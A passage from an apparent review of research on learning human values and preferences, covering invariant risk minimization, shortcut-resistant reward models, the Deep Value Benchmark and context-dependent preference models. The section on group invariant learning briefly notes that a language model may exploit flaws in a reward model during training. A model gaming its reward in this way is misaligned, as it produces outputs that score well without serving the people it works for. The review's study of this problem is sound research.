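Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) apply invariant risk minimization to inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They treat each expert who demonstrates a task as a separate environment. The experts share a goal, but each also has personal preferences, such as a favourite route. A learner that pools the demonstrations can mistake the most common route for part of the goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore try to learn the shared goal and filter out the personal preferences.

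In the simplest version of their method, the IRM penalty for each expert is the squared gap between the average features along the expert's own paths and the average along the paths that the learned reward predicts. Suppose one expert always goes left around an obstacle and another always goes right. A feature that marks the left-hand route averages 1 for the first expert and 0 for the second. The learned reward predicts a single average for both, and even the best compromise, 0.5, leaves a penalty of 0.25 for each. A feature that marks arrival at the goal averages 1 for both experts, so a reward that uses it can match them exactly. The penalty therefore favors a reward based on reaching the goal over one based on the route.

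In the first test, an agent had to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of simulated experts took different paths. The main text gives 40, 10 and 1 paths for the groups, but a figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3, so the largest group supplied either 78% or 93% of the data. The reward learned without the penalty fitted the recorded paths too closely, while the penalised reward reflected all three paths and improved further with a stronger penalty. In another grid, five groups supplied 50 paths each, and the penalised reward increased towards the goal, unlike rewards learned by other methods. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged these results by looking at maps of the rewards, so the results illustrate the idea but don't show how large the benefit is.

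For each of five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they then learned a reward from ten demonstrations, altered the physics and trained a new controller on the learned reward. They scored the controller by the true reward, which the learner had no access to. The table gives average scores after a change in body mass, for one of the three learning algorithms they tried. The smoothness penalty is an established alternative that stops the reward from changing sharply between similar situations.

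| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across all three algorithms, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some of these leads are much smaller than the variation in the results. For the ant with one of the algorithms, the two penalties averaged 230 and 221, each with a spread of more than 500. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, based on which setting performed best. A developer who has to learn the reward can't choose this way, because it requires knowing the true reward.

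The experiment also provides little evidence about preferences. The researchers produced the demonstrations by taking trained controllers and disturbing their actions with random noise, with a 30% chance at every time step. The "experts" therefore differed more in their errors than in their preferences. Even where experts have real preferences, the method is designed to discard them. This is sensible for teaching a robot to walk, but if the aim is to learn what one expert values, the learner may need to keep a preference such as a lifelong fondness for the scenic route.

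### Clicks and purchases

Recommender systems record the same person doing different things, which is closer to the data needed to identify lasting preferences. In *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) treat each kind of behaviour, such as clicking, saving or buying an item, as an environment. They assume that the same "intrinsic interests" underlie every kind of behaviour, and that outside influences, such as seasons, social surroundings and emotional states, make each kind depart from those interests. They aim to use all the records to predict one kind of behaviour, such as buying, without picking up noise from the others.

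Yan and colleagues' system compresses data about a user into a short list of numbers, then expands the list into a description of the user's preferences. Networks of this type usually learn by reconstructing their input. Yan and colleagues train theirs with an IRM penalty instead, so that a description learned from clicks also has to work for purchases. They combine the kinds of behaviour to create extra environments, which strengthens the constraints. They report that the system outperformed the best existing recommenders on all four real-world datasets they tried.

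Comparing clicks with purchases can remove only the influences that differ between them, so better predictions do not show that the system has found lasting interests. In winter, someone may both click on coats and buy them. The season then affects both environments in the same way, and IRM will keep its effect. To remove it, a developer would also have to split the data by date. The comparison could also remove a user's lifelong concern for thrift, because price may matter little when they browse and a great deal when they pay.

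Seasons also probably shouldn't count as noise, since they are a circumstance that affects what some people want, such as hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer.

### Groups that an algorithm finds

Preference data for chatbots often lack useful context labels, so Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, use an algorithm to find the groups. Their method applies when a language model is trained with a finished reward model. A classifier divides the language model's answers into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The language model is then trained to maximise the average reward minus a multiple of the variance between the groups' averages, which favours a high overall reward and a small gap between the groups. The two steps alternate.

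Suppose one version of the language model earns average rewards of 6 and 2 on two groups of equal size, and another earns 4 and 3.5. The first has a higher average, 4 compared with 3.75, but its variance between groups is 4, compared with about 0.06 for the second. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from each average gives scores of 3.6 and 3.74, so training favours the second version. The method penalises differences in performance between groups, whereas IRM looks for a constant relation between features and outcomes.

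Zheng and colleagues also adjust the usual penalty for straying from the language model's starting behaviour. They make it stronger for answers in the group that already earns high rewards, where the model is more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model, and weaker for difficult ones. They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a model trained in the standard way. The table gives the percentage of wins minus losses for the model trained with their method.

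| Version of the method | Harmful requests | Requests for help | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Equalised rewards only | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Adjusted penalty only | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Human judges gave the complete method similar leads of 12.9, 17.7 and 16.9 points. It had less of an advantage over direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on preference records without a separate reward model. On harmful requests, GPT-4 judged that it won 29.6% of comparisons with that method and lost 29.5%. The benefits mostly carried over to unfamiliar data. For example, the complete method lost 32.2% of comparisons on Reddit summaries to a model trained with no penalty for straying, but only 12.8% on summaries of news articles.

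These results are good evidence that the method makes training more reliable. But the method takes the reward model's scores as given, so it cannot correct a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences from people's choices. It also compares average scores on different prompts, and people's choices between answers to the same prompt don't determine how those averages should compare. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore be arbitrary, and closing it would not necessarily make the model equally good at both kinds of request.

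### Preferences in a context without labels

A developer may have many recorded choices in one context and none in another. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, present DIAL, a method for this case that needs labelled comparisons from the first context but only unlabelled text from the second. One part of the network, the critic, learns to identify the context from the language model's internal representation of each answer. The language model learns to change these representations to make the critic's task harder, while a reward component learns to predict the recorded choices. If training succeeds, answers from the two contexts have similar representations, and what the reward component learned in the first context applies to the second.

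The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match another set. Wu and Choudhury prove that the reward model's error in the new context is at most its error in the old one plus a multiple of this distance. The theorem assumes that one true reward function applies in both contexts, which is a strong form of premise 1. DIAL can't check this assumption because it has no data on choices in the new context. If people prefer concise summaries but longer stories, a reward model that learned from summaries and couldn't distinguish them from stories would wrongly score concise stories higher.

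Wu and Choudhury used a small language model with about 2 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in the new context.

| From the first context to the new one | Ordinary training on the first context | DIAL | Ordinary training on the new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 66% |
| Formal to informal English | 67.1% | 70.3% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |

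DIAL was less successful when the contexts differed more. In a fourth test, it learned from scores for short fragments of student essays and then had to score whole essays. The correlation between its ranking and the human graders' ranking rose from 0.508 to 0.556, but a simpler method that also trained the model to write the preferred texts reached 0.562. Training on scores for whole essays gave a correlation of 0.855.

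In the two tests with the clearest change of context, preferences had almost no chance to change because the labels came from the original texts. One test used Reddit answers machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, with labels recording which of the original answers Reddit users had preferred. The other used informal posts rewritten in a formal style, also with their original labels. The tests show that a reward model can recognise the same preference in different words, but not whether Korean speakers would have preferred the same answers.

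Another experiment is closer to the problem of the thorough family doctors. A model had to pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which were from the same category. If every training example contains four fruits, "choose whatever is not a fruit" works as well as the correct rule. Ordinary reward models often did no better than chance (20%) on other categories, while DIAL generalised to them without labels.

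Wu and Choudhury point out that this could still fail. If the first context always has a vegetable among fruits and the second always has a fruit among vegetables, the model can make the two contexts look alike and still learn "not fruit", which is always wrong in the second. They suggest using more varied data from the new context so that this shortcut no longer works, which means DIAL also depends on premise 3.

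### Removing shortcuts from a single dataset

Some researchers try to make a reward model ignore shortcuts without comparing environments. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal description of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor guesses people's choices from the non-causal part, and training alters the description to make those guesses fail. The two parts together must contain enough information to rebuild the original description, and a penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold. The method is meant to keep the score the same when only an answer's length or style changes.

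This procedure doesn't ensure that the causal part contains only causes. If a feature that helps predict choices is in the non-causal part, it helps the second predictor, so training pushes it into the causal part whether or not it is a reason for the choice. In the patient's original record, the doctors' specialty is one such feature. The limit on the causal part may lead the model to drop either specialty or thoroughness, but the data don't determine which.

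Nevertheless, CausalRM usually predicted preferences better than the other reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher, on data like the training set and on other datasets.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Better of two earlier methods | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, similar data | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other datasets | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
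| Dialogue, similar data | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other datasets | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

The gains are modest but larger than the variation between training runs. Language models trained on these scores also did better. On the other mathematics datasets, a language model trained with CausalRM gave the correct final answer 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.1% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. But a better answer in mathematics is mostly a correct one, so the mathematics results have little to do with what people value.

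Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. On dialogue like the training set, the shortcut lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. If they added the phrase to each answer independently, it appeared only in the preferred answer in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%. In the other 32%, both answers or neither had it, so it could not explain the choice. These pairs gave CausalRM plenty of evidence about people's other reasons, whereas the patient's record contains no such cases.

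Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead list the shortcuts before training. A program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as how much the answer flatters the user. Training then penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each listed feature, so the penalty before weighting is 0.36 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.01 for a correlation of 0.1. Training also gives slightly more weight to pairs of answers that are similar on the listed features, since these features can't explain why people preferred one answer to the other.

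On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, this method averaged 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival listed and 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. (The paper also gives the ordinary model's average as 83.6%, but that model's four category scores average 84.7%.) On another test, RM-Bench, the method averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. Its scores on that test barely correlated with length, tone or flattery, whereas an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. But on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, it chose correctly only 46.9% of the time, worse than guessing and worse than five of the twelve other models. Ye and colleagues give no error bars, so leads of less than a point may be due to chance.

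The list of features is the most doubtful part of the method. GPT-4o also rates each answer's creativity and helpfulness, and training treats these ratings the same way as length and flattery. But helpfulness is one of the main reasons people prefer one answer to another. The penalty is weak, so the reward can still depend on helpfulness, but a stronger penalty could remove much of what the reward model was supposed to learn. Even length is sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer, as when someone asks for a story.

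### The Deep Value Benchmark

In the Deep Value Benchmark, Ashkinaze and colleagues directly set values against surface features, which none of the studies above does. They describe deep values as second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense and shallow preferences as first-order ones. The benchmark uses six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including honesty, justice and avoiding harm, and five values from Schwartz's list: security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. Its twenty surface features include whether an AI system addresses people formally or informally.

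In each trial, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that an invented user made between two AI systems. The system that the user picks always combines the same value with the same surface feature. In a legal example, one tool avoids harm and adapts to its users, while the other corrects past errors and never adapts. If the user always picks the first kind of tool, the reason could be either that it avoids harm or that it adapts. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the surface features are swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm never adapts and the tool that corrects errors adapts to its users.

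Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 combinations of values, surface features and settings, such as healthcare, finance and education, which gave 12,000 test questions for each of nine models. The models predicted the choice that matched the value, rather than the one that matched the surface feature, only 30% of the time, and every model did so less often than chance.

The researchers also tried two other ways of asking, one in which the models reasoned step by step before answering and one in which the prompt explicitly told them to generalise the value. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the value.

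| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

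Step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall rate to 25%, perhaps because the models often mentioned the surface features in their written reasoning. The explicit instruction raised it to 33%. Larger models did not do better. In three of five comparisons between models from the same family, the smaller model followed the value more often. The average difference, regardless of direction, was 7 percentage points.

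How often the models followed the user's value depended more on the value than on the setting. They followed it 51% of the time when the user preferred tradition and 42% when the user preferred universalism, and least often for honesty and self-improvement. Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to rate each value, and found that the models were more likely to follow values they rated as distinctive and unpopular. This analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that distinctiveness caused the difference.

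### What the 30% means

Like the patient's record, the examples do not determine which prediction is right, so adding more did not help. The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. The benchmark measures what models assume when the evidence fits both explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the perfect correlation a worst case and accept that a model need not always predict by value. They suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more informative than the rate itself.

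The result with explicit instructions is harder to dismiss, because those instructions told the models to look for a value. In a separate test that stated the values behind the options, the models matched options to values accurately. This suggests that they could recognise a named value but had trouble working out which value the user's choices shared.

People took part in three checks on the materials. In the first, crowdworkers rated values and surface features on a scale from −2 for a deep value to +2 for a shallow preference. The averages were −0.98 for the values and 0.34 for the 38 pairs of surface features that GPT-4o had proposed. The researchers chose the twenty pairs that raters considered shallow, neutral and widely applicable. In the second, participants who learned which value a user preferred predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, participants correctly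 matched the options to their values and surface features in 98% of 210 trials.

These checks show that the descriptions are clear and that people find it reasonable for values to guide such choices. But people never had to infer the value from a series of choices, as the models did, so it is hard to say how far 30% falls short of human performance. People might also prefer the simpler explanation when someone has picked the adaptable tool forty times in a row.

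Ashkinaze and colleagues also note that the models learned from examples in a prompt, so training on a large set of preferences might give different results, and that the findings apply only to the values, surface features and models tested. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and language models have become far more capable since then. The step-by-step result may be especially dated, because it came from prompting models that were not specially trained to reason at length. The benchmark remains a good way to test newer models, but their results should not be assumed to match the published ones.

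### Human values or surface features

Most of these experiments tested robustness to surface features. CausalRM became less sensitive to a stock phrase, Ye and colleagues' reward model to length and flattery, and DIAL to a change of language or spelling. These improvements help with learning values, because a reward model that scores answers higher just for being long will misrepresent people's values. But a situational preference can also stay the same when surface features change. An annotator in a hurry may really want a brief answer, and will want one in Korean as well as in English, with or without a stock opening phrase.

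Zheng and colleagues tested something different, whether a language model performs evenly. The robot experiments did look beyond surface features for the goal behind several experts' behaviour, but that goal was part of the task, not something any of the experts cared about.

Of these systems, only the recommender compared the same people's behaviour across several activities, so it comes closest to testing premise 1. But clicking, saving and buying are all ways of choosing products, so a lifelong taste for vanilla ice cream would count as an intrinsic interest as readily as a concern for animal welfare. The researchers also judged the system by its recommendations, but people can keep buying things they wish they didn't want.

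The Deep Value Benchmark distinguishes values from surface features, but its users are invented and it does not test a method for comparing contexts. The value and the surface feature go together in every example, so such a method would have nothing to compare. Researchers could test one by adding a second batch of examples in which the pairing is weaker or reversed, then checking whether models switch to following the value. To test whether the method recovers human values, they would also need to use real people, record their choices in several areas of life, and ask them later which of the inferred preferences they stand by.

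## Keeping the effect of context in the model

A method that keeps only the preferences that stay the same across contexts can discard part of a value. Suppose Nora cares about the people around her. She helps a small child who is struggling to zip up a coat, but she doesn't take over when an adult colleague struggles with a presentation, because that would be patronising. She speaks kindly to both. If the data don't record who needed help, IRM will keep her preference for speaking kindly and drop her preference for stepping in, as it dropped the patient's wish for long consultations. An assistant trained on what remains would speak kindly to the child but have no preference between helping with the coat and watching.

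The main alternative is to keep the effect of context and model it. This means giving up premise 2, the claim that what varies with context is not part of a person's lasting values. The designer then has to say what stays fixed while the behaviour changes, and find a way to check it.

### Over-invariance

Nora's weight on stepping in does change between contexts, but a strong penalty can also remove features whose relation to the choice never changes. Suppose Nora likes friends who speak kindly and who ring back the next day, and in every recorded context the same people do both. A model that uses only kind words predicts her choices as well as one that uses both features, but it predicts wrongly when she meets someone who speaks kindly and never rings back. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this over-invariance in *DivIL*. They define a set of features as over-invariant if it is only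 part of the full invariant set and predicts just as well in the training data, but gives different predictions in new data.

They suggest two causes. The training environments may be too few or too similar to reveal that anything is missing. The penalty may also be so strong that a model does better by using fewer features, since each extra feature could incur it.

Their evidence is suggestive. In one simulation, eight invariant features had the same relation to the label in every environment, with different amounts of noise, and eight other features were spurious. Networks trained with IRMv1 or a similar method responded much more strongly to some of the invariant features than to others. This is weak evidence on its own, because any good classifier gives less weight to noisier features. In tests where a small pattern inside a larger graph determined the label, invariance methods often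 identified only part of the pattern.

Wang and colleagues got a more direct result on the coloured digits by removing the colour from the test images, which left only shape. Ordinary training scored 70.7% and IRM scored 66.7%, though IRM's score varied by about 2 points between runs. IRM had learned to ignore colour, but it seems to have learned less about shape as well.

Their remedy adds a second training goal, which is to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same example and different descriptions to different examples. This makes it harder for the network to discard detail. On the coloured digits, the remedy raised IRM's test accuracy only from 65.3% to 66.4%, and its accuracy on grey digits from 66.7% to 67.0%. The gain was larger on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy on the least familiar texts rose from 55.5% with IRM alone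 to 59.2%. But training with the new goal and no invariance penalty reached 57.1%, so part of that gain probably came from learning richer features in general.

None of these tests involved preferences, and the remedy would not help in the case of the child's coat, because the weight given to stepping in would still differ between home and work even if the network retained more information about stepping in.

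### A fixed trade-off and a changing saliency

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose a model in which the trade-off between a person's concerns stays fixed, while the circumstances change how much each feature matters to those concerns, which they call saliency. Their main example is a kitchen robot that may pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The owner cares equally about safety in both cases, but the heat changes how much the robot's distance from the stove matters for safety.

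The model has three parts:

1. A list of features that people can understand, such as the robot's distance from the stove, each scaled from 0 to 1.
2. For each feature, a learned map that takes the feature and the circumstances and returns a "calibrated" value, also from 0 to 1.
3. One fixed weight for each calibrated feature. The reward is the weighted sum.

To see how this works, let distance run from 0 (directly above the stove) to 1 (as far away as the robot can get), and heat from 0 (off) to 1 (full). A simple map is:

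calibrated distance = 1 − heat × (1 − distance)

Calibrated distance equals 1 when the stove is off, wherever the robot is, and equals the distance itself when the stove is at full heat. The robot can take a direct route, with distance 0.2 and quickness 1, or a detour, with distance 0.9 and quickness 0.4. A cautious owner gives calibrated distance a weight of 4 and quickness a weight of 2, while a hurried owner gives them weights of 2 and 4.

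| Heat | Calibrated distance, direct route | Calibrated distance, detour | Cautious owner prefers | Hurried owner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Direct, by 1.2 | Direct, by 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Detour, by 0.2 | Direct, by 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Detour, by 1.6 | Direct, by 1.0 |

The cautious owner's choice reverses as the stove heats up, although both weights stay the same. The two owners also share one map, so a robot that has learned how heat affects distance can reuse the map for a new owner or task and learn only the weights.

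If the learner used raw distance instead, the cautious owner's weight on it would be 0 with the stove off, 2 at half heat and 4 at full heat, while the weight on quickness would always be 2. If the data came from kitchens with different average heats and nobody had recorded the heat, IRM would discard distance and keep quickness. The robot would then always take the direct route, even over a stove at full heat.

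### Questions about one feature at a time

Choices between whole routes can't separate the weight from the saliency, just as the woman's choice at her father's deathbed couldn't separate the importance of honesty from its relevance. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, given the circumstances. The person can also answer that the two are equal.

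With the map above, someone comparing a robot close to a cold stove with one at distance 0.6 from a hot stove will pick the first. If the robot is near a cold stove in one picture and far from it in the other, the answer is "equal", which shows that distance doesn't matter when the stove is cold. The answer is also "equal" for a robot directly above a half-hot stove and one at distance 0.5 from a fully hot stove, since both have a calibrated value of 0.5. Comparisons like this last one show how much extra distance makes up for extra heat.

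For each feature, the learner fits a small neural network to these answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody has to label the relevant circumstance, because the network receives the whole state (23 numbers in the experiments) and must learn which parts matter. The person then compares whole situations in the usual way, and the learner uses those choices to set the weights.

### Tests with simulated users and 12 people

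Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features and two circumstances that could affect them, such as the stove's heat and how full the cup was. They compared their method with earlier ones that learn a shared representation from many tasks and then adapt it to a new task. Every method received the same number of preliminary questions, 100 when circumstances affected one feature and 300 when they affected all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs of situations that each method ranked correctly after these questions and a few comparisons of whole situations.

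| Task and features affected | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best rival, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best rival, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The largest gain, in the first row, is 14.9 percentage points, which the paper describes as up to 15%. When circumstances affected all three features, the method led by 4 to 10 points. The larger gains with one affected feature may come partly from extra information, since the method was told which feature it was and spent all 100 preliminary questions on it.

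The paper also reports that calibrated features needed a tenth as many preference comparisons as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes the preliminary questions. If one method needed 10 comparisons and another needed 100, and both required 100 preliminary questions first, the totals would be 110 and 200. The overall reduction gets closer to tenfold only if the robot reuses the same maps for many tasks.

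These results provide little evidence about whether people have fixed trade-offs, because the simulated users chose according to fixed weights on calibrated features, exactly as the method assumes. The results show that the method works well if the assumption is true.

Even then, the learned maps often failed to show that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of questions, which left parts of the range uncovered. Heat drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0, so the training data hardly ever included a stove that was off. Premise 3 applies here too, since a learner can't model the effect of a circumstance missing from its data.

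In a smaller study with real people, twelve participants answered 100 questions about how far a utensil should be from a person, depending on its sharpness, and 100 about how far the robot's hand should be from the stove, depending on the heat. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature and rated each version from 4 to 28 on how well it captured their own preference.

| Questions used | Average rating | Average rank (1 is best) |
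|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

People could clearly answer such questions, and about 50 were enough. They also disagreed about saliency. Seven of the 12 gave the same general description of the stove preference, that the hand should be farther away when the stove is hotter. One made an exception if the robot was holding a spatula, and another wanted the hand kept out of a circle around the stove but didn't care where it was outside the circle. So a robot may be able to start from a common map but would have to adjust it for many owners.

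### Weights that depend on context

Another approach keeps the meaning of each value fixed and lets its weight vary with the context. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) illustrates this with someone choosing a route. A shared function, learned from experts' judgements, scores how well each route serves values such as ecology and security. The ecology score might depend on a route's expected carbon dioxide emissions. Each person has a set of weights for each context, such as a business or leisure trip. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

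Suppose a route through the hills scores 0.9 for ecology and 0.3 for speed, and the motorway scores 0.2 and 0.9. On a leisure trip, with weights of 0.7 for ecology and 0.3 for speed, the hill route scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.41. On a business trip, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the motorway scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.42. The person's priorities can differ between the two trips in this model, but the rule that links trips to weights could persist, much like the if-then patterns that Mischel and his colleagues found in children.

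The two approaches can describe the same choices. If "safety" simply means distance from the stove, the cautious owner's choices fit either account:

| Heat | Fixed weights on safety and quickness | Saliency of distance | Context-dependent weights on safety and quickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 2 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

The second account implies that the owner does not care about safety when the stove is off. That seems wrong, because we know why people keep away from hot stoves. The business trip is harder to judge, because the traveller may care less about the environment on working days, or may care just as much but have more to lose by being late.

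Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues worry that their model could be too flexible. If the context includes the time of day, the model might assign a person different values at 9:00 and 9:01. They suggest limiting how many contexts can change the weights, for example by grouping similar contexts or using simple, human-readable rules. Their paper describes the design but reports no experiments. A later paper from the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), gives each simulated agent a single set of weights. That model is easier to learn, but it can describe the traveller only if the features already capture what differs between the two trips.

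A weaker restriction is to assume that similar contexts produce similar preferences. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) tests this with people who wore powered devices that assist the ankle or elbow. On average, a person's preferences became less alike as the contexts grew further apart. A model that shared information between nearby contexts needed five trials per context to reconstruct those preferences. A model that learned each context separately needed about eight for the ankle and six for the elbow to do as well.

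The shared model also predicted new responses better than separate learning did, but its advantage over pooling all the contexts was less consistent. For the ankle, its average improvement over pooling was 0.008 on the study's measure of error (95% interval −0.050 to 0.091), so pooling may have been just as good. Adding context to a model doesn't guarantee better predictions, even when preferences vary with context. The study measured real people's preferences, but these were about comfort in a device, which is very different from a value.

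### Commitments and responses

The models so far treat a change in a person's choices as a change in what they want under the circumstances. But their choices could also change because of how the question was asked. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate a person's commitments from the process that turns them into answers. The commitments are a set of weighted priorities. A priority may not bear on a particular question. For example, wanting to save as many people as possible doesn't help someone choose which of two groups to save if each has three people.

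For each question, the model adds up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill either someone's mother or 1,000 strangers, and the totals are 0.45 and 0.40. If the choice is between a plastic bag and an old sandwich, they might be 0.02 and 0.01. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, so in both cases it gives each option a nearly even chance of being chosen. Flanigan and Si call the first case "conflict" and the second "indifference".

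A forced choice hides this conflict, and people may settle it in ways that have little to do with their priorities. Flanigan and Si simulated people who, when undecided, flipped a coin, followed their single most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed ordinary noise, and its estimates of the weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions were usually still good, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39%.

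Letting people report indecision helped in the simulations. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights (at most 2) after 100 questions was 0.014 if the learner used these reports, 0.16 if people always chose and 0.34 if the learner discarded the questions people couldn't answer. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking. But indecision seems to be common. Flanigan and Si coded 20 interviews in which people decided who should receive a kidney, and 18 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

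Some commitments don't show up in pairwise choices. Suppose a parent has one treat to give today and one tomorrow, wants each of two children to get one, and very slightly prefers the elder. Someone asks the parent only who should get today's treat. To be fair, it should go to whichever child won't get tomorrow's. If the parent gives equal weight to both possibilities for tomorrow, the fairness considerations cancel out and the slight preference decides. The same happens when someone asks only about tomorrow's treat. A learner will conclude from these answers that the elder should get both treats, which is the parent's second-worst outcome, after giving both to the younger.

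Flanigan and Si prove that for priorities of this kind, unlimited pairwise comparisons are compatible with any weight that is at least 0 and less than 1. The relevant context is what happens in the other decisions, which a question about one decision leaves out. They propose asking people for their priorities first and then using the answers to interpret the comparisons, but they leave the details to future work.

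Flanigan and Si's division between commitments and responses is useful because it separates predicting what people will answer from learning what they are committed to. It doesn't show whether the commitments or the responses have changed in a given case. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that when people's trade-offs differ depending on how they are asked, the difference could lie in either or both.

### The flexibility objection

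The same objection applies to all these models. If context can change anything, the model can fit any choices, and the value it infers for the person depends on the designer's assumptions. For example, a model with three features and separate weights for each of 20 contexts has 60 weights to adjust. With only a few choices per context, it will fit almost any record, even one of random choices.

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2015) explains people's choices by which properties of the options motivate them. In this framework, a person's preferences over sets of properties can stay the same while the context changes which properties are "motivationally salient", which is close to the division between a fixed trade-off and a changing saliency. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what it means for a property to be selected in this way. Suppose you choose coffee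 over peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model that selects only the colour of the cup predicts the same choice, even though colour was not part of your reason.

One reply is that a model should predict choices that weren't used to fit it. The Paris School of Economics' summary of *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* describes a theory that only fits past choices as "postdicting". If the café runs out of red cups and serves coffee in blue ones, the two explanations of your choice make different predictions. But testing predictions can't separate the two accounts of the stove, because they make the same prediction at every heat. They differ only in whether they describe the change as one in saliency or in how much the owner cares.

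Questions about single features can also test whether the owner's trade-off is fixed. In the stove example, they show that distance 0.2 from a half-hot stove is equivalent to distance 0.6 from a fully hot one, and that 0.9 is equivalent to 0.95. If the trade-off is fixed, the choice between the direct route and the detour at half heat should match a choice at full heat between two routes with distances 0.6 and 0.95 and the same quickness as before. With weights of 4 and 2, the owner would take the longer route 55% of the time in both cases. If the owner instead cared half as much about safety at half heat, the detour would win only 38% of the time at half heat but still 55% in the matching choice at full heat, and this difference would be evidence against a fixed trade-off.

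Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not run this test with people, as their 12 participants answered only the questions about single features. The test also requires people to judge how well the robot respects a feature without considering how much they care about it. The study's instructions may have led participants to mix the two. Before answering, participants wrote down how they would like the heat to affect the distance, and a cautious person might want more distance for the same heat. The map would then include some of that person's trade-off.

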